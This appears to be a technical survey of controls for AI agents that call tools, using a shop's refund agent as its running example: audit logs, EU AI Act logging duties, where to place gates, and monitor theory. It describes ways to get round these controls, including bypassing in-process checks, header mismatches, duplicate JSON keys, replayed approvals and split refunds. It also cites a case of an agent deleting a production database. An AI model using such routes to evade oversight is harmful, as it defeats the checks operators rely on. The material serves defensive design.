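Recording an event in *AuditWeave* took 93 times as long as adding an item to a list in memory, but one processor core could still record about 44,600 events a second. The developers measured their own prototypes, and Figuera's measurements exclude the time needed to reach a public log. Even so, a refund that takes a second or more would hardly be slower if the server submitted its receipt in the background.

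### Reconstructing an incident

After an incident, investigators need to find out what the agent did and what led to it. Bindschaedler and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a production database. Investigators of that case would need to know which command ran, which safety check evaluated it and whether a person approved it.

The researchers planted failures in simulated logs to test how easily an investigator could find such information. When they searched a plain log for the relevant safety check, they got 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search by named field returned only the correct one. When they searched for whether one agent had delegated the action to another, the plain search returned 13 matches and the field search again returned one. The comparison favours their system, since they wrote both the incidents and the searches and compared it only with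 a basic log. The improvement came from well-organised fields, which the shop could use without cryptography.

The system also records hashes of the documents an agent retrieves. If a customer's complaint contained hidden instructions that led to a refund, an investigator could use the hash to confirm that a saved copy of the complaint matches the text the agent retrieved.

A company that buys a ready-made agent depends on the records its vendor makes available. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents they reviewed provided detailed action traces with visible reasoning. Another six showed summarized reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. The researchers relied on public documentation and vendors' comments, so they may have missed some products' records.

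### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to be technically capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use such systems, according to the guide *Record keeping*.

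These duties don't apply yet because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. National Law Review reports that stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

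The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, though an agent that screened the shop's job applicants could be. Zhao points out that even for high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. It also doesn't require hash chains or other cryptographic protection. Technical standards may add detail, but in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging was still a final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. Six months of logs would be enough for an accountant who asks about a refund after three months, but not for a dispute that begins after a year.

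### The privacy cost of full logs

A more complete log reveals more about the shop's customers. A complaint may contain a home address, a photograph of someone's living room or a mention of an illness. If the harness, gateway and server all log the complaint, it can leak from three places. Zhao therefore recommends that an independent record contain only the fields needed to check the claim, with limits on access and retention. To check the daily refund cap, the payment server needs the refund amounts and times but not the complaints.

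The shop can also keep the complaints outside the hash chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the full contents of each event, store them separately and put only their hashes in the chain. Each event has its own decryption key, so an auditor investigating three refunds can receive three keys without being able to read the other events. However, the system derives these keys from a batch key, so anyone who obtains the batch key can read every event in that batch.

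This design also complicates deletion. If the shop deletes only one event's key, it can recalculate that key from the batch key. Kodathala's gateway instead clears the encrypted contents and leaves the record and its hash in place, so the rest of the chain still verifies. The shop would also have to delete any copies in its backups. The remaining record may still identify someone through a time, an account or an order number. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that cryptographic deletion satisfies EU data protection law.

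Public receipts can reveal information even when they are encrypted. In Sello, anyone can see which service signed a receipt and which receipts share a token. If the refund agent used one token all day, a competitor who identified that token could count the shop's refunds without reading the receipts.

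## Where to place the gate that allows or refuses a tool call

A gate could have stopped the shop from refunding 5,000 euros for a lamp, whereas an audit trail can only prove afterwards that it did. The gate's position determines which calls reach it, how much information it has about them and how easily an agent can bypass it.

Designers of operating systems faced the same problem with ordinary programs. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, traces the standard answer to a 1972 study by J. P. Anderson, which described a reference monitor, a checkpoint between programs and the resources they use. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

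- Always invoked: no action reaches a resource without passing the checkpoint.
- Tamper-proof: the programs under control can't alter the checkpoint or its rules.
- Verifiable: the checkpoint is small enough for people to examine and test thoroughly.

### Four positions for the gate

An organization that runs its own agent can put the gate in the harness, a gateway, the tool server or the operating system. None of these positions meets all three requirements on its own.

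| Position | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Only for tools that a developer has connected to the check | Weak if the agent can run code on the same machine | Difficult, because a harness is a large program |
| Gateway | Only for traffic that passes through it | Strong on a separate machine | Feasible if the rules are simple |
| Tool server | For every call to its own tools | Strong on a separate machine | Feasible for one tool, harder across many servers |
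| Operating system | For every system call from a monitored process | Strong unless the agent can attack the kernel | Difficult, because a kernel is large |

A check in the harness has the most information. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) lists the user's original request, the conversation, the agent's memory and any visible reasoning as available there. The harness could therefore hold back a 60-euro refund if the customer had only asked when the lamp would arrive. But if someone adds a tool later and forgets to connect it to the check, its calls go through unchecked.

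Son describes three ways to defeat a safety library that runs inside the agent's own program. The program can skip loading the library, replace its checking function, or change the verdict from "refuse" to "allow" before acting on it. All three require code that runs with the harness's permissions. A model that can only request `check_order` and `issue_refund` can't do any of this, so a harness check is safer for the refund agent than Son's argument suggests. It is much less safe for an agent with a shell tool, because that agent may be able to edit the harness's files.

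A gateway receives the tool's name, its arguments and its declared format. Errico recommends that the harness also send the gateway the customer's request at the start of a session. Direct web requests, database connections, shell commands and access to local files bypass the gateway.

Every call to `issue_refund` must go through the refund server, but that server has no information about calls to other servers. If the agent sends a voucher through one server and a refund through another, neither server can calculate the total. The shop also can't add rules to a server that another company runs.

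In the operating system, a monitor can check requests to open a file, start a program or connect to a network address. An agent's program can't avoid making these requests, but they show little about what the action means. For example, refunds of 60 and 6,000 euros both appear as encrypted data going to the payment provider. Errico therefore treats the monitor as a backstop that can block forbidden addresses and files, not a complete gate.

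Son instead built an operating system, Anima OS, in which agents run in a sandbox and the kernel reads and checks each whole tool call before the tool runs. Son counted 59 routes from agents to the system. The gate covers 43 of them, and another 10 touch nothing that needs a check. The remaining six, which can store data, fetch it or exchange messages, have no gate yet. Son has withdrawn the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that the gate covered all of 123 routes. The kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, and the gate relies on a language model with seven billion parameters, so it is hard to call the result small enough to verify.

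A company that uses a hosted agent, such as ChatGPT, doesn't control the harness or the machine it runs on. Errico proposes that vendors call the customer's policy service before each action and wait for its answer. The customer would still have to trust the vendor to make that call every time.

Errico recommends placing gates in more than one position. The shop could put the refund limits in the refund server, where they also apply to calls that bypass the gateway. The gateway could check callers and apply rules that cover several tools, while the harness handles rules that depend on the conversation. A firewall could then block the agent's other routes to the network.

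### One decision in a gateway

Suppose the gateway receives a call to refund 60 euros on order 4417. It handles the call in this order:

1. Authenticate the caller. The gateway verifies the refund agent's token. Kodathala's gateway also requires a signature on each user message and ties every tool call to the latest verified message. The signature includes a single-use number and a time, so an attacker can't send an old message again. This would suit the shop's employees better than its customers, who have no signing keys.
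2. Resolve the real resource. The gateway looks up order 4417 in the shop's records and ignores any description of the order that the agent has added to the call.
3. Match a grant. A grant is a stored permission that names a caller, an action, the resources it covers and the period in which it applies. The gateway looks for one that fits this call.
4. Check the arguments. The refund is within the 100-euro limit and the daily cap, so it passes. For other tools, the gateway might check file paths, web addresses or recipients.
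5. Decide. The gateway allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person's approval.
6. Record the decision, with the caller, the order, the amount and the reason. A refusal in Kodathala's log has a reason such as `role_not_in_allowlist:member`.
7. Forward the call. The gateway adds the payment credentials, sends the request and returns the result to the agent.

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, gives an exact rule for matching a grant. Leaving out scopes, which limit a grant further, a call by caller *p* for action *c* on resource *r* at time *t* passes only if there is a grant *g* such that:

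*caller(g)* = *p*, *action(g)* = *c*, *r* ∈ *resources(g)*, and *g* is active at *t*

An employee covering for a colleague may handle that colleague's orders if the shop has issued a grant for them, because the rule doesn't depend on who owns the resource. Approval is an additional condition, so a manager's approval can't authorize a refund if the agent has no grant for refunds.

The order of the checks affects speed and safety. Son's gate runs its fast checks first, so an invalid call never reaches the slow language model. Kodathala's gateway counts only allowed calls towards its rate limits. If it also counted refused calls, an attacker could use up the refund agent's limit by sending forbidden ones.

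A correct decision to allow a payment can also become outdated before the payment goes out. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that is allowed to approve claims below $5,000. It approves one for $4,800, and then a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. In the paper's design, a controller stores the facts behind each decision and cancels the permission to proceed if one of them changes. The connector, which makes the payment, has to check with the controller again just before it acts. No new event may enter the record between that last check and the payment.

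### Headers that disagree with the body

Because MCP requests now name the tool in a header, the shop's gateway could send `check_order` calls straight to the server and `issue_refund` calls to a stricter check.

The server still has to reject requests whose headers disagree with the body, or a refund labelled `check_order` would skip the stricter check. When Liu removed this comparison from an otherwise protected test system, two more of the 18 attacks succeeded.

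Even when the names match, the gateway and the server may read the arguments differently. JSON text can contain a key twice, as in `{"order": 4417, "amount": 60, "amount": 6000}`. Some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last, so the gateway might check 60 euros and the server might pay 6,000. To prevent this, the gateway can reject duplicate keys or forward a new request built from the values it checked.

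### Why the gateway should hold the credentials

A gate that is easy to bypass isn't always invoked. Kodathala offers three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

1. A program scans the harness's configuration and reports an error if built-in shell, file or web tools are still on alongside the gateway.
2. The agent runs on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, without access to the host machine's files.
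3. The gateway keeps the passwords. The agent writes a placeholder, and the gateway replaces it with the real password only after allowing the call.

If the gateway has the only copy of the payment password, the agent gains little from finding another route to the payment provider, because the provider will reject its request. The connector in Bhadane and colleagues' design also holds the credentials, so the check doesn't depend on every developer remembering to call it.

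The drawback is that an attacker who takes over the gateway gets all its passwords, which Kodathala acknowledges would defeat the design. Narrower credentials limit the damage. As an example of overly broad access, Errico describes a calendar tool with administrator access to a company's entire Google Workspace, including email and files. The shop should ask the payment provider for a key that can only issue refunds, ideally with a limit that the provider enforces.

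### When the gateway fails

If the gateway crashes, refunds can either stop until it returns (failing closed) or continue without checks (failing open). Errico's specification forbids a mode that bypasses the policy, but it only recommends against letting harness checks fail open. A gateway that holds the only payment password fails closed automatically, because the agent can't pay without that password.

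Son's gate refuses every tool call while its language model is unavailable, even a harmless lookup such as the refund agent reading an order. In the published pseudocode, it does so without writing an audit record, although according to the text every decision gets one. When the model is available, the gate refuses a call only if the model labels it dangerous with a confidence above 0.90. If the confidence is between 0.70 and 0.90, the gate logs a warning and lets the call through.

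Partial failures are harder to notice. Kodathala warns that several copies of a gateway need a shared store of used message numbers. Without one, each copy can accept a message that another copy has already processed, and the gateway reports no fault.

### Liu's benchmark of eight rules

Liu tested whether the gate's position matters if the checks are the same. The November 2026 revision of the paper sets out eight rules, which it calls invariants. Here they are with examples from the shop:

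| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Text doesn't grant authority | "The manager agreed to 5,000 euros" in a complaint changes no permission |
| Approval requires a matching grant | A click can't allow refunds for an agent that has no grant for them |
| The gate identifies the real resource | The gate looks up the order and ignores the agent's description of it |
| Permissions belong to a particular caller | A courier's agent can't use the refund agent's permission |
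| A permission has a limited scope and period | A grant for lamp orders doesn't cover furniture orders and ends when it expires |
| Explicit transfers obey data labels | The gate won't pass a private complaint to a server that doesn't accept private data |
| Every refusal leaves its own record | The log entry for an earlier refund doesn't count as evidence for this one |
| Protocol and approval data fit the request | An approval for order 4417 works once and doesn't apply to order 4421 |

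The benchmark contains 18 scripted violations and 25 legitimate workflows. Ten of the violations concern actions and access to data, two tool lists that should be private, and six the protocol or reused approvals. The legitimate workflows include reading a colleague's note with permission, making approved changes and previewing a change without making it.

Liu compared HCP, the paper's own system, with a separate design that shares none of its policy or runtime code. HCP keeps permissions, tasks and stored data in one program. The other design divides the checks between a gateway and the service behind it. Liu also tested weaker configurations with only connection-level protections:

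| Configuration | Violations that succeeded | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checks on actions | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Connection checks, with every approval prompt accepted | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| Connection checks, with high-risk prompts declined | 3 of 18, with 1 unclear | 14 of 25 |
| HCP | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Gateway and service | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

The equal results support Liu's view that the checks matter more than whether one program or two perform them. But Liu wrote the rules, both designs and the tests, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that both designs implement the rules. They don't show how either would handle an attack Liu hadn't thought of.

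Liu removed HCP's checks one at a time, in 16 copies of its code. Removing grant matching let six more violations succeed, the largest increase. Removing the audit log let no extra violations through, since a log doesn't block anything. Removing the check on the real resource also left the main score unchanged, but a targeted test then exposed an unauthorized read. A check that seems unnecessary in a benchmark may therefore still prevent unauthorized access.

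#### Live models

Liu next used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models carry out simulated office tasks while an attacker tries to redirect them with text in the data. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro worked on 24 tasks. The gates allowed all reading but allowed only the changes that appeared in the benchmark's own solution to each task.

The attacker's text reached GPT in 141 of 144 attack sessions, but the model never tried to follow it. Without a gate, DeepSeek achieved four of the attacker's goals, including a money transfer and a phishing message to a colleague. With the gates, it made ten calls towards such goals, and the gates blocked all ten. The difference in attack success wasn't statistically significant, and only three of the 24 tasks contributed to it.

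The gates also made the models less useful. On tasks without an attack, GPT completed 19 of 24 with no gate, 16 with the gateway design and 17 with HCP. In a follow-up with three other models and 24 new tasks, no model attempted the attacker's goal, even without a gate. Those models completed 68 of 69 scored attack-free sessions without a gate, 60 of 68 with the gateway design and 59 of 67 with HCP.

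Liu then examined 241 changes that the gates had refused in the two studies. Of these, 219 differed in substance from the benchmark's solution, 15 used a tool that didn't appear in it, one was equivalent to it, and six were unclear. Looser rules about formats, city names and capital letters would have allowed none of them. But a refused change wasn't necessarily wrong, because a task can have more than one acceptable solution. A real shop also has no benchmark solutions from which to write its grants.

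#### Session budgets

A gate that checks one call at a time can't stop an agent from copying private text into an otherwise permitted message. Liu studied this with 12 scripted workflows on real MCP servers, in 132 combinations of workflow and gate. One remedy was a session budget, which restricts what the agent may send or write after it has read private data. Another gave the agent a handle to the private text, so it could pass the text to a permitted destination without reading it.

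| Situation | Check on each call | Session budget | Handle to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private text goes to a permitted web address | Leaks | Blocked | Blocked |
| Private text goes to a permitted private file | Copied | Refused | Copied |
| Agent reads private text, then sends an unrelated note | Sent | Refused | Sent |
| Agent already has the private text and sends it | Leaks | Blocked | Leaks |
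| Private text has a missing or wrong label | Leaks | Leaks | Leaks |

Under a session budget, reading a complaint that mentions an illness could prevent the refund agent from asking the courier about a different parcel. Liu considers handles essential because they prevent most of these leaks without stopping unrelated work. But the refund agent has to read the complaint to decide whether to pay, and it can't do that if it receives only a handle. Handles suit data that the agent only has to pass on, such as a customer's bank details.

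#### Latency, memory and limits

On a real MCP server, copying a file took 2.28 ms without a gate. HCP added 0.26 ms in one round of measurements and 0.31 ms in another, while the gateway design added 0.10 ms and 0.03 ms. HCP keeps every task and audit entry, so its memory use grew by 7.7 MB over 1,000 workflows, compared with 0.7 MB for the gateway design. At that rate, 1,000 workflows a day would add about 2.8 GB in a year. Liu hadn't built a way to export or delete the old records.

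Both designs assume that the host correctly identifies callers and that tool developers honestly declare what their tools do. Malicious code in the same process could bypass HCP's checks. HCP keeps its single-use approvals and audit records only in one process's memory, so a crash erases them and other copies of the program can't share them.

### Proposals and tested systems

The evidence for the other designs varies widely. Errico's AARM is a specification of what a gate must do, with no test of a working system. The rest have at least a prototype or a simulation, including *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a guard between the agent and its tools.

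| Work | Position of the gate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errico, AARM | Gateway, harness, operating system or vendor | Specification only |
| Kodathala, aiAuthZ | Gateway on a separate machine | Working gateway, live models and simulated tasks |
| Son, Governed MCP | Kernel of a purpose-built operating system | Working prototype and 101 labelled tool calls |
| Bhadane and colleagues | Controller, with credentials in a separate connector | Replay of 42 scripted cases |
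| Qin and colleagues, AIRGuard | Between the agent and its tools | Live models on two benchmarks |

With aiAuthZ in place, none of Kodathala's attacks succeeded with any of the 15 models. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows directly from the policy, which denied the caller the dangerous tools. A comparison on nine cases is more informative because it isolates the effect of checking identity. The full design blocked all nine, while rules about arguments alone blocked four. In the other five, the attacker posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner may use. However, Kodathala wrote the argument-only system as a simplified competitor and didn't test another developer's product.

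Kodathala also tested the gateway on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where it blocked seven calls that served the attacker, though none of the attacks had fully succeeded without a defence. The gateway also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%.

In Son's tests, a gate combining fixed rules with a language model caught 30 of 37 dangerous calls and wrongly blocked 9 of 64 harmless ones. Without the model, the gate caught only 10 dangerous calls. Son wrote and labelled the test calls, and the gate doesn't yet connect to outside MCP servers over HTTP. The model helps most with free-form actions such as shell commands. The shop can use a fixed rule for refunds, because a refund of 150 euros exceeds the limit regardless of a model's judgment.

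In Bhadane and colleagues' replay, 15 approvals became invalid before the action was complete. Their controller stopped 14 of the actions in time, and the other had to be compensated afterwards. The simpler system they compared it with missed all 15, but they had designed it never to recheck an approval. The controller also sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the simpler system. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary policy check just before the action could catch many of the same changes.

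Of these five, AIRGuard has the broadest tests with live models. It distinguishes text that may inform the agent from authority to act, which can come only from the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent. On AgentTrap, a benchmark with 91 attacks, it reduced the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5%. On another benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 76% of legitimate tasks with AIRGuard, compared with 52% and 42% with two competing defences. Putting the same policy in the model's written instructions helped only modestly, which supports putting the check in code.

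### Delay and the single point of failure

A gateway that applies fixed rules adds little delay to each call. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 ms per decision and Son about 0.01 ms. Neither figure includes a network trip to a separate gateway, which might add a millisecond or so within one data centre. In Liu's tests with live models, GPT took 4.6 seconds for a typical request, so nobody would notice the added delay. People usually object to gateways because they slow every call and because everything behind a gateway stops when it fails.

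A gate that uses a language model is slower than one that only applies fixed rules. Son's gate took 358 ms per call on the default model and handled calls one at a time, which limits it to about 2.8 calls a second. That is enough for a shop that issues eight refunds a day, but an operator would need more than 160 copies of the gate to handle the roughly 460 calls a second that pass through Claude's connectors. It would make sense to use the model only for calls that fixed rules can't settle.

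The concern about failure is more serious, but an operator can run several copies of the gateway behind a load balancer, which is easier when requests are self-contained. The copies still need a shared record of the day's refund total and of approvals already used. If each copy kept its own record, an agent could use a single-use approval once at every copy. Refunds stop if the shared database fails, so it needs a standby too.

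Refunds already stop if the refund server or the payment provider fails, so the gateway adds one more dependency to an existing chain. If the gateway fails, the shop's refunds are delayed, but an employee can issue urgent ones by hand. A gateway failure is a bigger problem for an agent that restarts failed servers at night, because refusing its calls keeps those servers down longer. Its operator could give it a second route for a few reversible actions, with credentials that work only for those actions and limits that the servers enforce themselves.

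## Rules that depend on earlier actions

A gate that checks only the current call can't enforce the shop's daily cap of 500 euros. It would let the agent issue twelve refunds of 60 euros in a day, 720 euros in total, because each one is below the 100-euro limit. An agent can also get around the approval rule by splitting a refund. If the shop owes a customer 150 euros, the agent can pay 90 and then 60 without a staff member's approval.

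Errico uses the term "compositional risk" for cases where each action satisfies the policy but the actions together violate it. Earlier events can also make an action permissible. Under Errico's scheme, a gate would normally block an agent from deleting database records, but would allow it if the user had asked the agent to clean up test data.

### One cap and several gateways

Suppose the shop runs three gateway instances behind a load balancer, and each keeps its own daily total in memory. If the load balancer spreads the twelve refunds evenly, each instance handles four and counts 240 euros, so all twelve pass. Each instance would allow eight refunds before refusing one, so the shop could pay out 1,440 euros in a day.

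The shop could instead give each instance a third of the cap, about 166 euros. Each would then allow two refunds and refuse a third, which would bring its total to 180 euros. The agent could never exceed the cap, but it could issue only six refunds a day instead of eight. If most of the calls went to one instance, that instance would refuse refunds while the other two still had money left.

A single counter in a shared database lets the agent use the whole cap, but two simultaneous calls can still break it. Suppose the counter stands at 420 euros:

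1. Gateway A reads 420, adds 60 and gets 480, which is within the cap.
2. Gateway B also reads 420 and gets 480.
3. A forwards its refund and writes 480 to the counter.
4. B forwards its refund and also writes 480.

The shop has now paid 540 euros, but the counter shows 480, so the gateways would even allow another refund of 20 euros.

To prevent this, the gateway has to check the total and reserve the money in one step. It sends the database a single command to add 60 euros to today's total if the result is at most 500. The database carries out such commands one at a time. It raises the total to 480 for A and then rejects B's command, because the result would be 540. If the payment provider later declines A's refund, the gateway subtracts the 60 euros from the total. If the gateway never learns the outcome, it should keep the money reserved until someone has checked the provider's records.

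Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, tested the same principle on single-use permissions. In each of 100 trials, 32 attempts to use one permission ran concurrently, and exactly one succeeded. The researchers work for a security company. Their test used a single in-memory store, so it doesn't show how a database with several copies would behave.

### What a gate can enforce by watching and refusing

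Computer scientists studied which rules a gate can enforce long before anyone built AI agents. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program's actions and halt it when it is about to break a rule. An execution σ is the sequence of actions in one run of the program, and it may be infinite. A policy *P* is a condition on the set Σ of all executions the program can produce. Schneider calls a policy a property if one can judge each execution separately, using a test *P̂*:

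*P*(Σ) is true if and only if *P̂*(σ) is true for every σ in Σ

For the daily cap, σ is a sequence of refunds in which refund *i* has amount *a_i* and date *d_i*. The test is:

*P̂*(σ) is true if and only if, for every date *d*, the sum of all *a_i* with *d_i* = *d* is at most 500

The gate allows a proposed call *c* after a history *h* only if *P̂* is true for *h* followed by *c*. If *h* contains eight 60-euro refunds from today, a ninth would bring the total to 540 euros, so the gate refuses it. The gate can check *c* against the 100-euro limit without knowing *h*.

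Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. If an execution breaks a safety property, it does so at some definite point, and nothing afterwards can repair it:

if *P̂*(σ) is false, then σ has a finite beginning σ′ such that *P̂*(τ) is false for every τ that starts with σ′

The proof follows from what a monitor can observe. It observes only one execution, so it can't enforce a rule that compares different executions. It can't observe later actions, so it must stop a sequence that breaks the rule now, even if a later action would have made the sequence comply. It must also stop a forbidden execution after a finite number of steps. The daily cap is a safety property because no later refund can lower a total of 540. Basin et al. (2012) place access rules based on history in the same class.

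Several sensible rules for the shop fall outside what a gate can enforce:

- **Every valid complaint eventually leads to a refund.** This isn't a safety property, because the refund may always come later. A gate also can't bring it about by refusing other calls.
- **Every customer gets an answer within 24 hours.** This is a safety property, but halting the agent doesn't stop the clock. Schneider points out that a monitor could enforce a similar limit if it counted the program's steps instead of seconds.
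- **The courier learns nothing about a customer's illness.** Nobody can judge this from one execution, because it depends partly on what the agent would have written if the customer had been healthy.

A gate has to replace a rule like the last one with a stricter rule that it can enforce. Schneider's example is a monitor that stops a program from sending anything after it has read a file. The stricter rule also blocks harmless messages, a problem Liu found with session budgets.

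A gate usually refuses one call and lets the agent continue, whereas Schneider's monitor halts the whole program. Schneider argues that letting monitors do either doesn't change which rules they can enforce. More importantly for the shop, his monitor starts afresh whenever the program starts. The gate has to treat all the refund agent's runs as one long sequence, because otherwise the total would restart at zero with each run.

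#### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can also suppress or insert actions, which they model as edit automata. Suppose the shop requires an entry in its accounts for every refund. A refund without an entry breaks the rule, but adding the entry a moment later fixes the violation, so the rule isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only halt the agent would have to block any refund that came before its entry. An edit automaton can hold the refund until the agent writes the entry and then release both, or it can write the entry itself.

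Ligatti and colleagues proved that these monitors can enforce strictly more than safety properties. By their definition, a good monitor must be sound, meaning that the actions it lets out always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of sequences that already obey the rule. A gate that refused every refund would enforce the daily cap soundly, but it wouldn't be transparent because it would also block refunds within the cap.

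An agent normally waits for the result of one tool call before it chooses the next, unlike a program that keeps producing actions while one is held. Holding back a call can therefore cause a deadlock. If the gate holds a refund until it receives the accounting entry, and the agent writes the entry only after the refund succeeds, both wait forever. To avoid this, the gate would have to write the entry itself or refuse the refund with an explanation.

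### How much a gate has to remember

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, classified policies by the information a monitor needs to enforce them. His monitors record which events they have allowed, but not in what order or how often. Such a monitor can block messages to the courier after the agent has read a private complaint. But if it records only that the agent has used `issue_refund`, it can't distinguish one refund from eight, so it can't apply the daily cap.

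*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) divides rules for agents into four classes. Action-local rules need only the current call. Relational rules also need data from earlier in the run, and metric rules limit how long ago an earlier event may have happened. Content-semantic rules depend on the meaning of free text, which a monitor that checks only the structure of calls can't judge. The shop's rules could include all four:

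| Rule | What the gate has to remember | Class |
|---|---|---|
| One refund is at most 100 euros | Nothing | Action-local |
| The agent looks up an order before refunding it | The orders it has looked up | Relational |
| Unapproved refunds on one order total at most 100 euros | A total for each order | Relational, with a sum |
| A preview is at most ten minutes old when the agent pays | The time of the latest preview for each order | Metric |
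| Refunds total at most 500 euros a day | One total, reset at midnight | Metric, with a sum |
| The refund is a fair answer to the complaint | The complaint, which someone must then interpret | Content-semantic |

The third rule stops the agent from splitting a 150-euro refund into 90 and 60. The gate must store a number for every order, which takes more storage than the daily cap, but even a busy shop could manage that easily. Schneider likewise expected real policies to need only modest memory, although a monitor could in theory need an unlimited amount. On the recorded runs that *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* examined, five of its rules needed only the current call. Gates that check each call separately may therefore do well on such data even if they could not enforce the shop's daily cap.

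*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) writes a policy as a function π(*A*, *P*, *s\**, Σ). *A* is the agent, *P* is its path so far, *s\** is the action it proposes, and Σ now stands for information shared by all the organization's agents. An ordinary list of permitted tools uses only *A* and the type of *s\**. The daily cap also needs the amount in *s\** and the day's total, which belongs in Σ because several runs contribute to it. The gate can keep a few values, such as a total, a step count or a note that someone has given approval, and update them after each step instead of rereading the whole path for every call.

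*ActGov* (2026) also reduces the history to a small set of records and updates it after each verdict. For the shop, a refused refund therefore shouldn't add 60 euros to the total.

*Sapien* (2026) instead defines which sequences of calls an agent may make. A call passes only if the history, with that call added, could be the beginning of a permitted sequence. The shop could allow this one:

`check_order(x)`, then `preview_refund(x, a)`, then `issue_refund(x, a)`

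Because *x* and *a* must keep the same values throughout, an agent that previewed 60 euros for order 4417 couldn't then pay 90 euros or refund order 4421. The language also lets sequences overlap, so the agent could work on two complaints at once. When a condition depends on what a text means, a policy can call a separate language model to classify the text. This is useful for judging a complaint, but it brings back some of the uncertainty that fixed rules avoid.

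Kaptein and colleagues also allow a rule to return a probability that an action violates it. The gate then combines the results of all its rules, π_1 to π_n:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π_1)(1 − π_2) … (1 − π_n)

If ten rules each return 0.1, then *v* = 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65. The gate could therefore block an action even though every rule returned a low value. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem but report no experiments on how often it occurs. They recommend that organizations first run a new rule without enforcing it and check which actions it would have blocked. For the daily cap, the shop only needs a rule that returns 0 or 1.

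### Where to keep the history without a session

Since July 2026, MCP has had no session in which a gate could keep these values. The shop can still store them in a shared database, have the client carry them in a signed token, or try to reconstruct them from traces.

#### A shared store

For the daily cap, the shared store is the best choice because every gateway can reserve money from the same total. If the store fails, the gateways should refuse refunds until it recovers. If the store has several copies that take a moment to synchronize, two gateways can read 420 from different copies and both allow a refund, a failure that is harder to notice than an outage.

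Kaptein and colleagues describe a commercial policy engine with this weakness, made by Kyvvu, the company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. The engine's shared state becomes consistent only after a delay, and they acknowledge that it may miss violations when many actions happen at once. They consider the delay acceptable for most rules. A spending cap needs the stricter kind of store, because an agent that issues refunds quickly is most likely to exceed the cap during that delay.

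#### A signed token

After each refund, the gate could return a signed token that contains the new total, and the client would send it with the next request. The signature prevents the client from changing the total from 420 to 120. But the client can still send an earlier token with a total of 60, or send two requests with the same token. To detect reuse, the server has to keep a record of used tokens, so it still needs a shared store.

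MCP has a similar problem when a server asks for input and gives the client some state to send back. According to Liu, the protocol requires servers to protect the integrity of that state if it affects authorization. If an operation must happen at most once, the server must also enforce single use itself. When Liu removed the single-use check from a test system, a replayed approval worked a second time.

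Tokens work better for facts that permit an action and remain true. For example, a token could record that the agent looked up order 4417 at 14:02 and found no earlier refund on it. If the client loses the token, the gate refuses the refund and the agent has to look up the order again. An expiry time limits the use of old information, but the payment server must still check for a refund made since the lookup. Facts that forbid an action, such as "this agent has read private data", don't belong in a token that the client controls, because the client could leave them out and regain permission to send messages.

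#### The trace

A gate could use the trace identifier in a request to check whether the same run had already looked up an order, but the trace may be incomplete. Programs often send their spans to the collection system in batches, so the eighth refund may be missing when the ninth arrives, and sampling can remove it altogether. A client can also start a new trace and appear to have no history. The daily cap covers many traces, so looking up a single trace would not be enough to enforce it.

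Traces are therefore more useful for finding violations afterwards. Kaptein and colleagues note that this may be the only option when a company uses another vendor's agent and receives its logs but can't intercept its actions. The shop could discover the ninth refund this way, but only after the customer had received the money.

#### A monitor on a persistent channel

If the refund agent sends all its calls over one WebSocket, a monitor on that channel receives them in order. It can handle them one at a time and keep the total in memory, so two calls on the channel can't both read 420. It also doesn't need an identifier to group the calls.

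These advantages last only as long as the channel does. If the monitor holds the total only in memory and crashes after the seventh refund, the next channel starts from zero and allows eight more, so the agent would have paid 900 euros in all. A second agent with its own channel would also get its own total. The monitor can write each reservation to a database before it forwards the call and read the total back after a restart, but it then needs a shared store, as does a gateway that handles self-contained requests. The persistent channel still preserves the order of one agent's messages, which helps with rules about sequences but not with a cap shared by several agents.

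### Systems that restrict sequences and data flow

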